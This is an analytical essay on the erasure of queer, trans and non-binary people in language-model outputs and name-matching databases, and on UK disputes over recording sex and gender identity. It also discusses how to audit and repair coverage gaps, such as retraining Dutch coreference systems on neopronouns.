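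The texts about queer people differed in topic from those about each of the other two groups, and the difference was statistically significant for every model and setting. They mentioned pronouns and misgendering more often, and conversations with queer patients turned disproportionately to sexual health or medical transition. With thousands of texts, though, even a small difference is statistically significant. The scores also can't be compared between settings, because the software generated a new set of topics for each.

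Recommendation letters were a partial exception. All three groups' letters shared many topics, and Ghosal and colleagues describe the result as close to parity. They conclude that models can avoid the problem, since they largely do so here. The format may also help, because a letter about a student's work leaves less room for other topics than a chat with a friend does.

Finally, the researchers asked people who identified as LGBTQ to guess whether texts from everyday conversations were about a queer person. Three people rated each of 204 texts by Gemma and 204 by Llama. A statistical model then separated texts with a recognisable sign of identity from those where the raters were only guessing. It estimated that 38% of Gemma's texts about queer people and 74% of Llama's contained such a sign. Raters recognised the sign in nearly all of these texts.

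The exact percentages depend on debatable choices, such as counting a rating at the midpoint of the five-point scale as "queer". When the researchers counted it as "not queer" instead, the evidence for dividing the texts into clear and ambiguous ones no longer held up in the same way, but their other two conclusions did.

A prompt that calls someone a gay man may lead the model to treat that fact as relevant. The comparison with "straight man" partly addresses this concern, since that prompt also mentions orientation. But the comparison doesn't show how models write when a user's identity comes up only in passing, which Ghosal and colleagues leave to future work.

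### Do models understand queer slang?

Denitto and Savoldi tested how well four models understood queer slang by asking them to define terms used in 1,024 Urban Dictionary sentences. The sentences covered 77 of the researchers' 118 terms. The models' automatic scores barely differed, so the researchers also checked 200 definitions by hand, half from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and half from Llama 4 Scout.

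When the prompt gave only the word, 26% of Claude's definitions and 28% of Llama's were wrong, often because the models gave the everyday meaning, such as the animal for "bear". That is hardly a failure, since the prompt did not mention slang. When the prompt included an example sentence and said that the word was queer slang, none of the checked definitions was wrong, though 10% of Llama's were only partly right. With this context, both models could define the rare word "lesbotorium", which neither could define from the word alone.

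The sentence and the hint were added together, so the hand-checked sample can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The researchers had also discarded hostile and vulgar sentences, which may be harder to interpret. A current model reading a real post would normally have the surrounding sentence, though. Some otherwise good definitions still didn't mention that a term came from Black or Latinx queer communities, or that outsiders could cause offence by using it.

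### The QueerAF investigation

In October 2026 QueerAF, a British LGBTQIA+ news outlet, reported that AI models framed trans people as a medical or legal issue in 94% of responses. In *Revealed*, Parsons (2026) explains that the outlet and the researcher Chloe Turner put 168 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which gave 504 responses. The questions came from a survey of QueerAF's readers and covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, politics and personal experience.

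The 94% is the share of responses with at least one legal or medical term, so it doesn't show that 94% of the responses treated trans people mainly as a medical or legal problem. An answer mostly about someone's family or friendships would count if it mentioned the NHS once. An answer about healthcare can hardly avoid medical terms, and an answer about policy will probably mention a law. A comparable set of questions about another group, such as religious minorities, would help to show how unusual the figure is.

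Some individual chatbot answers are better evidence. According to QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026), a person who asks what "non-binary" means may get a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. In another answer, Claude said that the risk trans women pose to other women in public toilets is "statistically negligible", then called the matter highly contested. QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) objects that such answers present trans people as a debate. It adds that about a fifth of the responses with legal or medical terms drew on the Cass Review, an inquiry into NHS gender services for young people, and that few of those said it was disputed. QueerAF considers the review discredited.

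QueerAF has an interest in the result. It has banned generative AI from its journalism since 2023, and it published the findings alongside a membership drive that offered its own reporting as the alternative. But it also reported that the researchers rated four in five responses fully accurate and found nothing acutely harmful in two thirds, which it called "better than feared".

### When is a narrow portrayal erasure?

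The groups in these studies appear in the output, sometimes conspicuously. Katzman, Shelby and their colleagues define erasure by what is missing, so under their definitions a model that writes at length about a gay man's difficult aunt has not erased gay men, though it may have stereotyped them. If a patient asks about a broken arm and the model asks about hormones, Shelby and colleagues' category of quality-of-service harm fits better, because the patient gets worse help than other people do.

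A narrow portrayal can still erase part of what it portrays. Liu and colleagues allow the target of erasure to be something other than a whole person, such as queer people's ordinary lives or the part Black communities played in creating a slang word. Turner makes this kind of criticism of the chatbots, arguing that they rely on clinical and legal authorities and pass over what trans people know about their own lives. Corvi and colleagues' account supports the same point, since treating a varied group as uniform makes the social order look simpler than it is.

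One story about family conflict is not enough to show harm. The harm lies in how often such a theme recurs where nothing calls for it. Some queer people do experience family conflict, and a model that never mentioned it would leave out something real. Ghosal and colleagues accept differences between groups that reflect documented differences in people's lives. A developer could reduce topic divergence to zero by making a model ignore identity altogether, but that would also be a form of erasure.

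Erasure is also easier to judge when there is an original to compare the output with. Suppose a newspaper profile of River Lindqvist devotes nine paragraphs to xyr work on the ice sheet and one to xyr pronouns, and a chatbot's summary covers only the pronouns. The summary includes River and xyr gender, and every sentence may be accurate, but it erases xyr work. An invented conversation about the holidays has no original, so people can reasonably disagree about what a fair range of stories would include.

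## Is it always better to be recorded?

Leaving River Lindqvist out of a database of notable scientists looks like it harms River, but xe might prefer not to be in it. A record can bring a person money, medical care and recognition, but it can also help hostile people find them.

Governments find it hard to plan for people they don't count. Catherine D'Ignazio, a professor at MIT, told News Is Out (2024) that people need data to persuade those in charge of resources. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar point about the NHS, which has little or no data on how gender affects the health of trans and non-binary patients. If a common drug worked badly alongside hormone treatment, doctors might see the problem in individual patients without ever noticing the pattern.

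Records can also protect people whom outsiders rarely see. Nell Gaither, president of the Trans Pride Initiative, gathers and shares data about LGBTQ prisoners in Texas, though she warns that others can use such data to do harm. Records also preserve memory. When the Pentagon took down its story about the first female US fighter pilot, it removed a source that future historians might have used.

But being counted doesn't guarantee help. Dogan, also quoted by News Is Out, said that even people who prove they exist don't get the resources they need.

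### How a record can expose someone

A program that correctly links a person's old and new names can reveal that the person changed names. Suppose River published xyr first papers under another name. A database can credit River with those papers only by linking the two names. If it displays the link, every reader can see River's deadname and may guess that xe is trans or non-binary.

*Counting the Countless*, Keyes's essay on data science in Real Life, describes how records that reveal someone is trans build up. Someone who changes their name and gender marker may have to deal with a phone company, a government office, a doctor and a bank, and many of these then hold a record that the person is trans. A background-check website can later publish the old name next to a phone number, so that anyone who searches for the number finds it, and better matching software makes this more likely.

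Governments have also used registers to persecute people, and a family missing from one of these registers would have been harder to find. Hoffmann (2020) gives several examples in *Terms of inclusion*. Special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee peoples helped the US government prepare to force them west of the Mississippi. Population records in Germany, Poland and the Netherlands helped the Nazis identify Jewish and Romani people, and registration systems from Belgian colonial rule aided the genocide of Tutsi people in Rwanda. US officials used census data to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. D'Ignazio, who argues for counting, also gives this last example.

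Removing names from a record reduces the risk but doesn't always eliminate it. According to an article in Scientific American, it might be possible to undo the anonymisation of US census data, and trans children are among those at risk. For example, one census might list a five-year-old boy at an address, and the next might list a fifteen-year-old girl there and no boy of that age. Anyone who reconstructed both entries would have found either a mistake or, quite possibly, a trans teenager, even if neither census asked about gender identity.

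Members of small groups are easy to identify even from totals. If one person in 200 is trans, a company with 200 employees will have about one trans employee. If a table shows that this person works in a department of four, readers can narrow the possibilities to four people.

### Who gains from better categories?

Hoffmann, who studies data ethics at the University of Washington, argues that when a company answers criticism by adding categories or collecting more varied data, it keeps all the power it had before. Her objection would apply even if every record were secure.

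One of Hoffmann's examples is the dating app Tinder. After reports that other users were harassing trans people, Tinder added more gender options and filters, and advertised them. Hoffmann accepts that finer controls can reduce harm to individuals, but she argues that they leave trans users to manage their own safety while the company still decides which identities users can select. Companies that make such changes also gain good publicity, more detailed data to sell or use for advertising, and some protection from regulators.

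Hoffmann also thinks that talk of inclusion makes it harder to reject a system altogether. If people always blame a system's problems on including too few people, they will always respond by collecting more data and never ask whether to switch it off. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that facial recognition worked less well on darker-skinned faces. Microsoft responded by announcing that its system had become better at recognising gender across skin tones, and IBM released a large, balanced set of faces. Hoffmann also mentions low-paid workers who secretly photographed homeless people and students to make a facial recognition dataset more diverse, though it is hard to see how the people photographed gained from being included.

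Keyes reaches a similar conclusion using the example of some health insurers that set premiums by tracking what their customers buy. If the tracking misses a small neighbourhood shop, the insurer will misjudge the diets of people who shop there, and it can fix the error by putting a sensor in the shop. But Keyes objects to the tracking itself, so making it more accurate doesn't answer the objection. In the more serious case of police facial recognition, Keyes cites Zoé Samudzi's argument that a system which recognises Black people more accurately will make policing harsher for people whom the police already target.

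Keyes also doubts that anyone can count trans people without distorting who they are. Even if a survey lets people describe their gender in their own words, whoever analyses it has to sort the answers into groups and decide, for example, whether "bigender" belongs with "nonbinary". Keyes sees a drawback in adding a third option to identity cards too, because it supports the idea that gender is fixed and that the state determines it. Keyes advises people to refuse to take part in such systems where they can, and hopes for a kind of data science that gives people control over their own data.

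I find the argument about sorting less convincing than the one about tracking. Grouping answers loses detail, but a researcher can keep the original words and explain how they were grouped. If a survey leaves out the question, there are no answers to keep. Keyes's own case against gender recognition software relied partly on counting the papers that treated gender as binary, so numbers can be as useful to critics as to administrators.

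Hoffmann's claim that inclusion deflects criticism is also hard to assess, because she discusses selected examples rather than measuring the effect, and calls her reading "open-ended and provocative". One of her own notes contains evidence against the claim. While she was revising the paper, IBM said it would stop working on facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would no longer sell it to the police. Their promises to do better had evidently not ended the pressure on them, although Hoffmann says the long-term effect was unclear.

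Refusing to be recorded is also more practical with some systems than others. A shop can do without facial recognition, and most people can do without Tinder. But Cameron, the trans man whose childhood vaccination records disappeared, needed the NHS to keep them. People who depend on a public service can't easily refuse to be in its files, and they are often the people missing records would hurt most.

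### What consent can and cannot do

One reply to Hoffmann and Keyes is that an organisation can ask people how they identify. Australia's census of August 2026 asked about gender identity and sexual orientation for the first time. *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that both questions were optional and open only to people aged 16 or over. The answers included "nonbinary", "prefer not to answer" and a space for another term. The government had dropped the questions two years earlier as "divisive", then changed its mind.

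Optional questions produce less reliable counts. If a town has 100 non-binary residents and 40 prefer not to answer, the census will count 60. If 80 of 100 decline in a more hostile town, it will count 20, and planners may conclude that the more hostile town needs fewer services for non-binary people. A teenager who hasn't come out may also be unable to answer freely if a parent fills in the form.

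People who consent to one use of their data have not agreed to every later use, and no promise made today can fully bind a future government. Hoffmann adds that the choice itself can be unfair, since a person may have to accept an organisation's terms or go without what it offers.

Still, people can consent to part of a record. River might want a database to list xyr research but not xyr gender, or might agree to an entry under xyr current name only. Software that compiles entries from newspapers usually has no step for requesting either kind of permission.

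### Two claims of erasure

British campaigners and academics disagree about whether official records should hold a person's sex or their gender identity. Each side says the other's approach makes a group disappear from them.

In 2024, the then Conservative government commissioned Alice Sullivan to review the question. Sullivan (2025), in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and policies and concluded that there had been a "widespread loss of data on sex". Her clearest evidence comes from about 500 surveys stored at the UK Data Service, a research archive. The table shows the more recent ones. Some surveys in each column used the word "gender" in the question.

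| Period | Surveys | Asked about sex | Asked about gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | 73 | 73 (100%) | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 68 | 66 (97%) | 2 (3%) |
| 2015–2019 | 69 | 47 (68%) | 22 (32%) |
| 2020–2023 | 70 | 23 (33%) | 47 (67%) |

The change is large and rapid, but each survey appears in only one column, so the figures don't show how many asked about both. Sullivan also acknowledges that questions mixing the two ideas still reveal most people's sex, because most people give the same answer either way.

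Lost information matters most in small categories. Suppose hospitals treat 1,000 female and 10 male patients for breast cancer, and record 1% of the female patients as male. The female total falls by only 1%, but the male total doubles. Errors can also harm individuals. Walsh and O'Byrne Mulligan's BBC article *Public data should not conflate sex and gender, review says* reported Sullivan's finding that patients had missed cancer screenings and officials had overlooked criminal convictions because of how organisations recorded sex and gender identity.

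The campaign group Sex Matters makes a related argument about the digital identity system the government is building. Its *Digital ID can't be gender self-ID* (2025) says that the NHS, the Passport Office and the driver licensing agency mix three things in one field: biological sex, legal sex (which a person can change with a gender recognition certificate) and self-declared gender identity. Even if most entries in such a field match people's biological sex, nobody can tell from the field alone which ones do. In *Scotland's Census 2031*, For Women Scotland objects that Scotland's 2022 census let people answer "What is your sex?" according to their gender identity, and says this made the census worthless to many women.

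Jay Todd and Felicity Callard published the first peer-reviewed response to Sullivan's review in February 2026. They argue that the review promotes the "systematic exclusion and erasure" of trans and gender-diverse people, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026). They object to researchers assigning people a birth sex regardless of their wishes. They also argue that some intersex people find it hard to answer a question with only two options accurately, and that a less rigid approach to sex can make medical care safer.

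Sullivan's review recommends a binary question on sex and separate questions on trans identity, with answers such as "trans woman", "trans man" and "non-binary" and a space for other terms. The university's summary says the review wants all data on sex and gender to follow a single binary model, but that describes only the sex question. Sullivan argues that mixed questions fail trans people too, because researchers can't use them to follow what happens to distinct groups. In an employment example from Personnel Today, leaving non-binary employees out of the data makes it impossible to compare the experiences of those who are male and those who are female.

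She does not give her two questions equal status, however. She wants government-commissioned research to collect data on sex by default, but on gender identity only where an organisation has a use for it. A department could follow her advice and record River only as male or female. She also wants reports to use "women" to mean adult human females, so a table of men and women would count a trans woman as a man. Her critics think this obscures who trans people are, which is erasure in the sense that Dev and colleagues use.

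In Liu and colleagues' terms, the two sides have different targets in mind. Sullivan is concerned about information on sex, while Todd and Callard are concerned about trans people's genders. A single field can't preserve both, so each side can be right about what the other's preferred version would lose.

Critics also question the review's independence. PinkNews' *Government asked to reject ‘biased’ review by academic* (2025) reports that two LGBTQ+ organisations called the review biased because Sullivan sits on the advisory board of a gender-critical group. Gender-critical campaigners believe that sex can't be changed and that gender identity should not override it in law and policy. In TransActual's *Statement on the Sullivan Review*, Kevin Guyan of the University of Edinburgh objects that a gender-critical campaign group carried out research for the review. Callard found no evidence that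 trans people helped to design, analyse or write it, although Sullivan interviewed LGBT advocacy groups. These are good reasons to check her evidence, but they don't show that her survey counts are wrong.

### Would recording both solve it?

Sullivan, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the NHS's 2026 standard all favour separate fields in some form. Sex Matters points out that a 2009 NHS standard already defined "sex" and "current gender" separately and warned that users might confuse them.

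One objection is that the two fields together can reveal that a person is trans, a risk the NHS guidance acknowledges. Sullivan herself makes a similar argument against collecting both sex and legal sex, which she says would risk identifying people with gender recognition certificates. The same reasoning applies to sex and gender identity. She advises organisations to consider the size of the dataset, how many trans people it is likely to include and what the data is for.

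Ministers raised a similar concern in 2025, after members of the House of Lords added rules on the accuracy of personal data to a bill on digital identity. The government said one of the rules would force public bodies to reveal that someone's recorded sex had changed. Chris Bryant, a minister, argued that a landlord should not have to know both a tenant's sex at birth and their gender. Sex Matters replied that the system would share each fact only with the person's consent, and that a landlord checking someone's right to rent would have no reason to ask about sex. That is a reasonable answer for landlords if the system works as designed, but it is less reassuring about hospitals, where staff may be able to open the whole record.

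A second objection is to making the question compulsory. Sullivan would let people skip the sex question in some surveys, but not necessarily in medical records or data used for safeguarding. TransActual says that many trans people already avoid doctors because of how they have been treated in the past, and predicts that the NHS's new approach will leave gaps in patient data. Nobody has yet measured this effect, but if more trans patients stay away, a mandatory field will make the data less complete.

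Todd and Callard also object to recording sex by observation. Sullivan says that organisations may lawfully do this if they label the entry as an observation, and that asking someone's sex face to face can seem rude. Callard warns that observers could misclassify both trans and cisgender people. Later users can see from the label how the information was obtained, but the label doesn't correct a wrong guess.

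### UK policy in late 2026

The health service has moved furthest. In March 2025, Nottingham Post's *Data on biological sex 'key for patient safety'* reported that Wes Streeting, then health secretary, had promised to act on Sullivan's findings. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, the government later attributed the work on separating sex and gender in NHS standards to her report and to "other clinical safety risks". The new standard followed in April 2026. According to The Christian Institute's *NHS embeds biological sex in core data*, Sullivan called its mandatory field for sex at birth "an important step forward for patient safety and care".

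The Professional Records Standards Body (PRSB), which publishes the standard, says in its *CIS release notes v2.01* (2026) that it removed the old items "following consultation". This seems to conflict with TransActual's complaint about a lack of consultation with patients, but both statements could be true if PRSB mainly consulted clinicians and software suppliers.

Hospitals' use of information about sex has also become more contentious. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England policy for trans people* (2026) summarises a Guardian report from October on new guidance that would stop trans people from using same-sex wards. In its own assessment, NHS England found that trans patients could face delays and a greater risk of being treated in corridors. A patient who expects this has a stronger reason to keep their sex at birth out of the record.

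Official statistics are less settled, partly because the last census question on gender identity went badly. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether people's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth. Sullivan cites research by Biggs, who concluded that the question was flawed and produced spurious data. The statistics regulator has since withdrawn the results' status as accredited official statistics.

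A confusing question distorts the data on a group most when the group is small. Suppose a million people answer, of whom 3,000 are trans and answer correctly. If just 0.3% of the others misread the question and give the answer meant for trans people, they add 2,991 to the count, and about half of the people counted as trans are not. The group looks larger than it is, and its circumstances can be hidden because about half the answers about jobs, housing or health come from other people.

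The Office for Statistics Regulation told the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census in England and Wales, to test the question further and consider the version used in Scotland. Government statisticians are also developing new standard questions on both sex and gender identity. They had held seven discussions with other departments when the Government Analysis Function published *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards*.

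It is still uncertain whether the 2031 census will ask about gender identity. ONS (2025) opened a public consultation on which topics to include and received 722 responses. In *Civil servants back down on plans to quiz people*, a post on the forum Mumsnet, IwantToRetire (2026) reposted a March news story saying that officials had dropped the idea of asking people whether they are transgender. But in late April ONS (2026) said it was still evaluating the responses and would publish its recommendations later in the year. Parliament will confirm the final questions.

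## How can erasure be measured and reduced?

To find out whether a database leaves out a group, auditors have to count the people missing from it by comparing the finished database with a separate list of people who should be there. Testing the software alone isn't enough, because it may find one group's names or pronouns less often than another's without necessarily keeping anyone out of the database.

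### How to audit a finished database

The auditor first writes down the inclusion rule, for example "scientists with at least five press mentions last year". This settles what the database ought to reflect and what a better one would contain, both of which Liu and colleagues want anyone who alleges erasure to specify. An auditor who chose the rule after seeing the results could make the gap look larger or smaller.

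Next, the auditor needs a reference list of people who meet the rule, made without the software. A list made with the same name finder would omit the same people, and the database would look complete. Readers could go through a random sample of articles, note every scientist they find, and then search the remaining articles by hand to count each scientist's mentions. Someone who appears in fifty articles is far more likely to turn up in the sample than someone who appears in five, so the auditor has to give less famous people more weight. Otherwise the list will consist mostly of well-known scientists, whom the software is least likely to miss.

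Suppose the list contains 200 eligible people from each of two groups, and the database includes 180 of the first and 150 of the second. Coverage is 90% and 75%, a difference of 15 percentage points. If *p* is a group's coverage and *n* the number of its members on the list, the 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

which runs from about 8 to 22 points. The formula treats each list as a simple random sample, so weighting would usually make the interval somewhat wider.

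The auditor then checks what each program did with the missing people's articles. The invented figures below show where the database might have lost these people.

| First step that lost the person | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| The articles never reached the software | 8 | 10 |
| The software missed the name | 4 | 9 |
| The software missed the pronouns, so the total fell below five | 2 | 22 |
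| The software split the person into two entries | 3 | 6 |
| An editor rejected the entry | 3 | 3 |
| Total missing | 20 | 50 |

Pronouns account for 20 of the 30 extra people missing from the second group, so the developers should probably start there. But the software can fail on the same person at several steps. If it missed someone's name in two articles and their pronouns in six, fixing either problem might be enough to include them. The auditor can test this by correcting one step by hand, rerunning the others and counting how many of the missing people now appear.

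Average performance is a poor guide to gaps between groups. When Moslemi and colleagues compared ways of choosing which pairs of records to check, the method that kept the most true matches in a music collection still had a gap of 7.5 points between dance music and other music. They concluded that developers may have to work on reducing such gaps directly.

### What can an audit learn about a small group?

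Suppose the auditor finds only 20 eligible people who use neopronouns, and 12 of them are in the database. Coverage is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, using the Wilson formula, a standard method that works for small samples. Compared with the first group's 90%, this is good evidence of a gap, but the gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 52 points. If the developers made a repair and 15 of 20 people in a new sample were in the database, the auditor couldn't tell whether the repair had worked.

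If those 20 are all the eligible people, the database is missing eight of them, and the auditor can report that number without an interval. The interval matters for conclusions about other people, such as those who will qualify next year.

An auditor can get a larger sample by taking articles about several hundred scientists who use "she", replacing the pronouns with "xe", and running the whole system on both versions. Any systematic change in who enters the database comes from the pronouns. This test can't detect losses with other causes, such as an unusual first name or a change of name.

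### Finding out who belongs to which group

Guessing people's groups from their names would undermine an audit of software that fails on names, because the software may miss the same people whose names are hard to classify. Asking people which groups they belong to is better, though some won't answer.

Often the auditor doesn't need to know anyone's identity. If the suspected fault concerns pronouns, the auditor can group people by the pronouns used for them in the articles. For names, the groups could be people with hyphenated surnames, or people whose first names are also ordinary words. This shows which names and pronouns cause errors, but not how the errors affect non-binary people or an ethnic group.

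It is risky to measure representation using only a database's own records about its members. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined entries for 6.5 million people in Wikidata, the public knowledge base that supports Wikipedia. Among people with a stated gender, 28.71% were women, with a 95% interval of 0.04 percentage points either way. But nearly a fifth of the entries had no gender listed. If all of those people were men, women would make up 23% of the total, and if all were women, 43%. The interval is narrow because the database is huge, but it doesn't account for the missing data.

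Other details were much rarer, with only 1.2% of the entries giving an ethnicity and 0.23% a sexual orientation. Three quarters of the stated orientations were not heterosexual, presumably because editors rarely think to record that someone is straight.

Kronk compared most of these figures with shares of the world's population. This helps describe Wikidata, but it can't show how many people who met its criteria are missing. Studies of Wikidata's gender gap have typically counted only men and women, so *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, could not establish whether the gap extends to other gender identities.

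### When the reference list omits people too

A reference list can have the same gaps as the database it is used to check. *Speaker Mining* (2026) describes a project that compiled data on the guests of public broadcasts. It reports that 37.7% of the guests had no link to Wikidata, where women, private citizens and regional public figures are underrepresented. An auditor who used Wikidata as the reference list would therefore overlook many of the people most likely to be missing elsewhere.

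If the list omits eligible people at random, the estimate of coverage is less precise but still right on average. The estimate is too high if the people missing from the list are also more likely to be missing from the database.

With two lists, an auditor can estimate how many people are on neither, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose a list of prizewinners has 120 eligible scientists, a learned society's list has 100, and 60 people are on both. The society's list contains half of the prizewinners. If it also contains half of everyone else, the total is 200:

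120 × 100 / 60 = 200

The two lists name 160 different people, so about 40 are on neither. If the database covers 75% of the 160 but only 40% of the other 40, its true coverage is 68%.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. It often does, since winning a prize can lead to membership of a society. The overlap is then too large, so the estimated total is too low. The method therefore works worst for people whom every institution overlooks.

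### Audits of professors on Wikipedia

Researchers have done similar audits of Wikipedia, where people write the biographies. *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?* (Adams, Brückner and Naslund, 2019) checked which of 2,978 sociologists at American research universities had a page. Women and people of colour were less likely to have one. Differences in rank, career length, citations and department reputation explained only about half of the gaps.

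The other half is some evidence that Wikipedia adds to the inequality already in universities. But Adams and colleagues warn that the measures of notability may be biased, since women and scholars of colour receive fewer citations partly because of who they are. If so, adjusting for citations understates Wikipedia's gap. The researchers also inferred people's race partly from names and photographs, so some classifications may be wrong.

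A more recent audit had the opposite result for women. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026) describes a census of 5,825 biologists at American research universities, in which 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had a Wikipedia biography. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The women were more junior on average, and junior staff seldom have a biography, so the overall figures understate the difference. Among associate professors, 3.13% of women and 0.87% of men had a biography.

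Neither audit measures coverage exactly. Being a professor isn't enough to qualify for a Wikipedia page, so a low percentage doesn't mean that the rest were wrongly left out.

Volunteers' work may partly explain the biology result. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found men about twice as likely as women to have a biography, and that projects such as Women in Red have since written many articles about women. This fits the idea that people can close a gap by adding entries by hand, but doesn't prove it, because the earlier studies covered other fields.

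Adding the missing people also complicates the next audit, which needs a new reference list. If developers simply add everyone the auditor found missing, coverage of the old list rises to 100%, but people who were never on it are no better off.

### Changing the inclusion rule

The easiest remedy may be to change the rule rather than the software. In the earlier example, River Lindqvist had ten press mentions, but because the software missed most uses of "xe", xe had only a 42% chance of reaching the minimum of five. Lowering the minimum to three would raise that chance to 98%. Counting only mentions by name, and lowering the minimum to match, would treat River and Anna Berg alike.

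A lower minimum also lets in more mistakes and more people with little press coverage. It does not help people whose names the software never recognises. An audit of any remedy should therefore count false entries as well as missing people.

### Retraining software on altered pronouns

Remedies for the software itself include training it on more varied names, using models that process names letter by letter, and giving neopronouns their own tokens. A study of Dutch compared two other remedies for coreference resolution.

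Dutch is a hard case because its gender-neutral pronouns are new and are also common words with other meanings. In 2016, about 500 people took part in a vote organised by Transgender Netwerk Nederland and chose *hen*, which can also mean "them". Some people instead use *die*, which can also mean "that" or "who".

Van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024), in *Transforming Dutch*, trained a coreference system on a standard collection of Dutch text in which the gender-neutral pronouns *hen* and *die* were never used as singular personal pronouns. They made four copies of the test documents that differed only in their pronouns. To remove other clues to gender, they replaced names with codes and replaced words such as "mother" with neutral ones. Their main measure was the share of pronouns that the system linked to at least one earlier mention of the same person.

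One remedy was to train the system further on text in which *hen* or *die* replaced every "he" and "she". The other removed the gender information by replacing each of these pronouns with a label for its grammatical role, such as subject or object. This was meant to teach the system to treat any word in that position as a pronoun.

| System | *hij* (he) | *zij* (she) | *hen* | *die* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
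| Original | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% |
| After training on altered pronouns | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| After training with gender removed | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% |

Altering the pronouns almost eliminated the gap. Removing gender did not help, probably because the labels don't occur in real text, so the system still had no training on *hen* or *die* as a singular pronoun.

In a separate run, just seven altered documents raised the score for *die* from 66% to 78%, and 30 raised it to 84%. Full retraining lowered the system's overall score on ordinary text by only about half a point.

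Training on *hen* and *die* raised the average score for six sets of unfamiliar Dutch neopronouns only from 47% to 53%. The results depended heavily on spelling. Before being retrained on either pronoun, the system scored 85% on *zhij*, which resembles both *hij* and *zij*, but 36% on *zem*. When van Boven and colleagues retrained the system on each neopronoun separately, 15 documents were enough to raise the average from 50% to about 85%. Developers will therefore need to add new pronouns as people adopt them, but each addition can require little data.

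These scores are likely to be better than those for a real database. The measure counts links between pronouns, so a chain of pronouns with no link to a name could score well without crediting anyone. The same program altered both the training and test documents, which were originally about men and women. Van Boven and colleagues caution that the gains may not carry over to real writing about non-binary people, and acknowledge that they did not involve non-binary people in the work.

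### Finding people whom an index left out

Software can also reduce erasure that people caused. The Dutch National Archives hold about 10,000 wills, mostly from the 18th century, of people who served the Dutch East India Company. In the 19th century, archivists compiled an index of the people who made the wills, but listed only the European men. They left out wives who had made joint wills with their husbands, and the local and enslaved people mentioned in them as heirs, creditors, concubines or property.

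Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022), in *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition*, trained software to find everyone mentioned in these wills. Ordinary name recognition would miss many enslaved people, because the wills often refer to them without naming them. One mentions only "the male slave" who was released with 300 rixdollars. The researchers therefore had six annotators mark both named and unnamed people on 2,193 pages, about 4% of the collection. They recorded gender and legal status only where the will stated them, and did not infer anyone's ethnic origin.

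The best model found 65% of people's names. For people, places and organisations together, the best figure was 59%, even though a partly correct result counted as a success. The old handwriting made the task harder, because the program that transcribed it got 5% to 7% of the characters wrong.

The old index omits nearly all of these people, so missing a third of the names is a less serious fault here than it would be in a new database. An incomplete list could still help someone looking for an ancestor, as long as the archive warns users that a person's absence from it means little. The published scores for legal status are averages, so they don't show whether the software finds enslaved people as often as free ones. In 2022 the researchers had not yet added their results to the archive's index, and wanted to improve the software first.

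Being findable also has a drawback in this case, because the wills describe people as property and an index that labels them "enslaved" repeats the owners' categories. Luthra and colleagues recognise this problem and call for continuing discussion with the public about how to widen access respectfully.

### What human review can catch

Many systems score each possible name or match, and developers can have a person review the doubtful ones. Record linkage programs already do this with pairs of records whose scores fall between two thresholds.

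Reviewers see only the cases that the software flags as uncertain. A coreference system that doesn't recognize "xe" as a pronoun produces no uncertain link for them to check. Suppose that, in the audit above, the software flagged 15 of the 20 people missing from the first group but only 20 of the 50 missing from the second, and that reviewers restored 80% of those flagged. Coverage would rise from 90% to 96% in the first group and from 75% to 83% in the second. The gap between the groups would shrink only from 15 percentage points to 13.

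Reviewers can find more of the confident mistakes by also checking a random sample of what the software rejected. This is slow, because if one rejected phrase in 1,000 is a missed name, they will read about 1,000 phrases to find each one. They can save time by concentrating on the kinds of names and pronouns that an audit has shown to cause trouble. Concentrating on the most frequently mentioned people, as JRC-Names did, helps the people least at risk of erasure.

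People make mistakes too. Luthra and colleagues compared the marks that different people made on the same pages, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.5 to 0.6 when the marks had to cover exactly the same characters, and 0.7 to 0.8 when they could differ by up to ten characters. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where a mention began or ended, which matters little for deciding whether someone is in the text. These results come from difficult historical documents and don't show how well reviewers would correct a modern database.

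### Keeping names as people write them

A database can store a person's name exactly as it appeared and make a simplified copy, without accents or hyphens, for comparison. If the developers later find that their simplification merges different people or splits one person's entries, they can redo it from the original names, which they couldn't do if the database had kept only the simplified copies.

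If a form requires a first name and a surname, someone with a single name has to invent a second one or leave the form unfinished, and clerks may fill the gap in different ways. Allowing single names, long names and every script removes a source of mismatches before any software runs.

These measures are supported more by reasoning about how matching works than by tests of how many people they would restore to the record. They also don't help someone who has changed names completely. To match that person's records, the database has to store the former name, and it should let as few people as possible see it.

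### The right to correct a record

In the European Union, people have a legal right to correct inaccurate data about themselves. The EU's highest court applied this right to gender in the Deldits case in March 2025.

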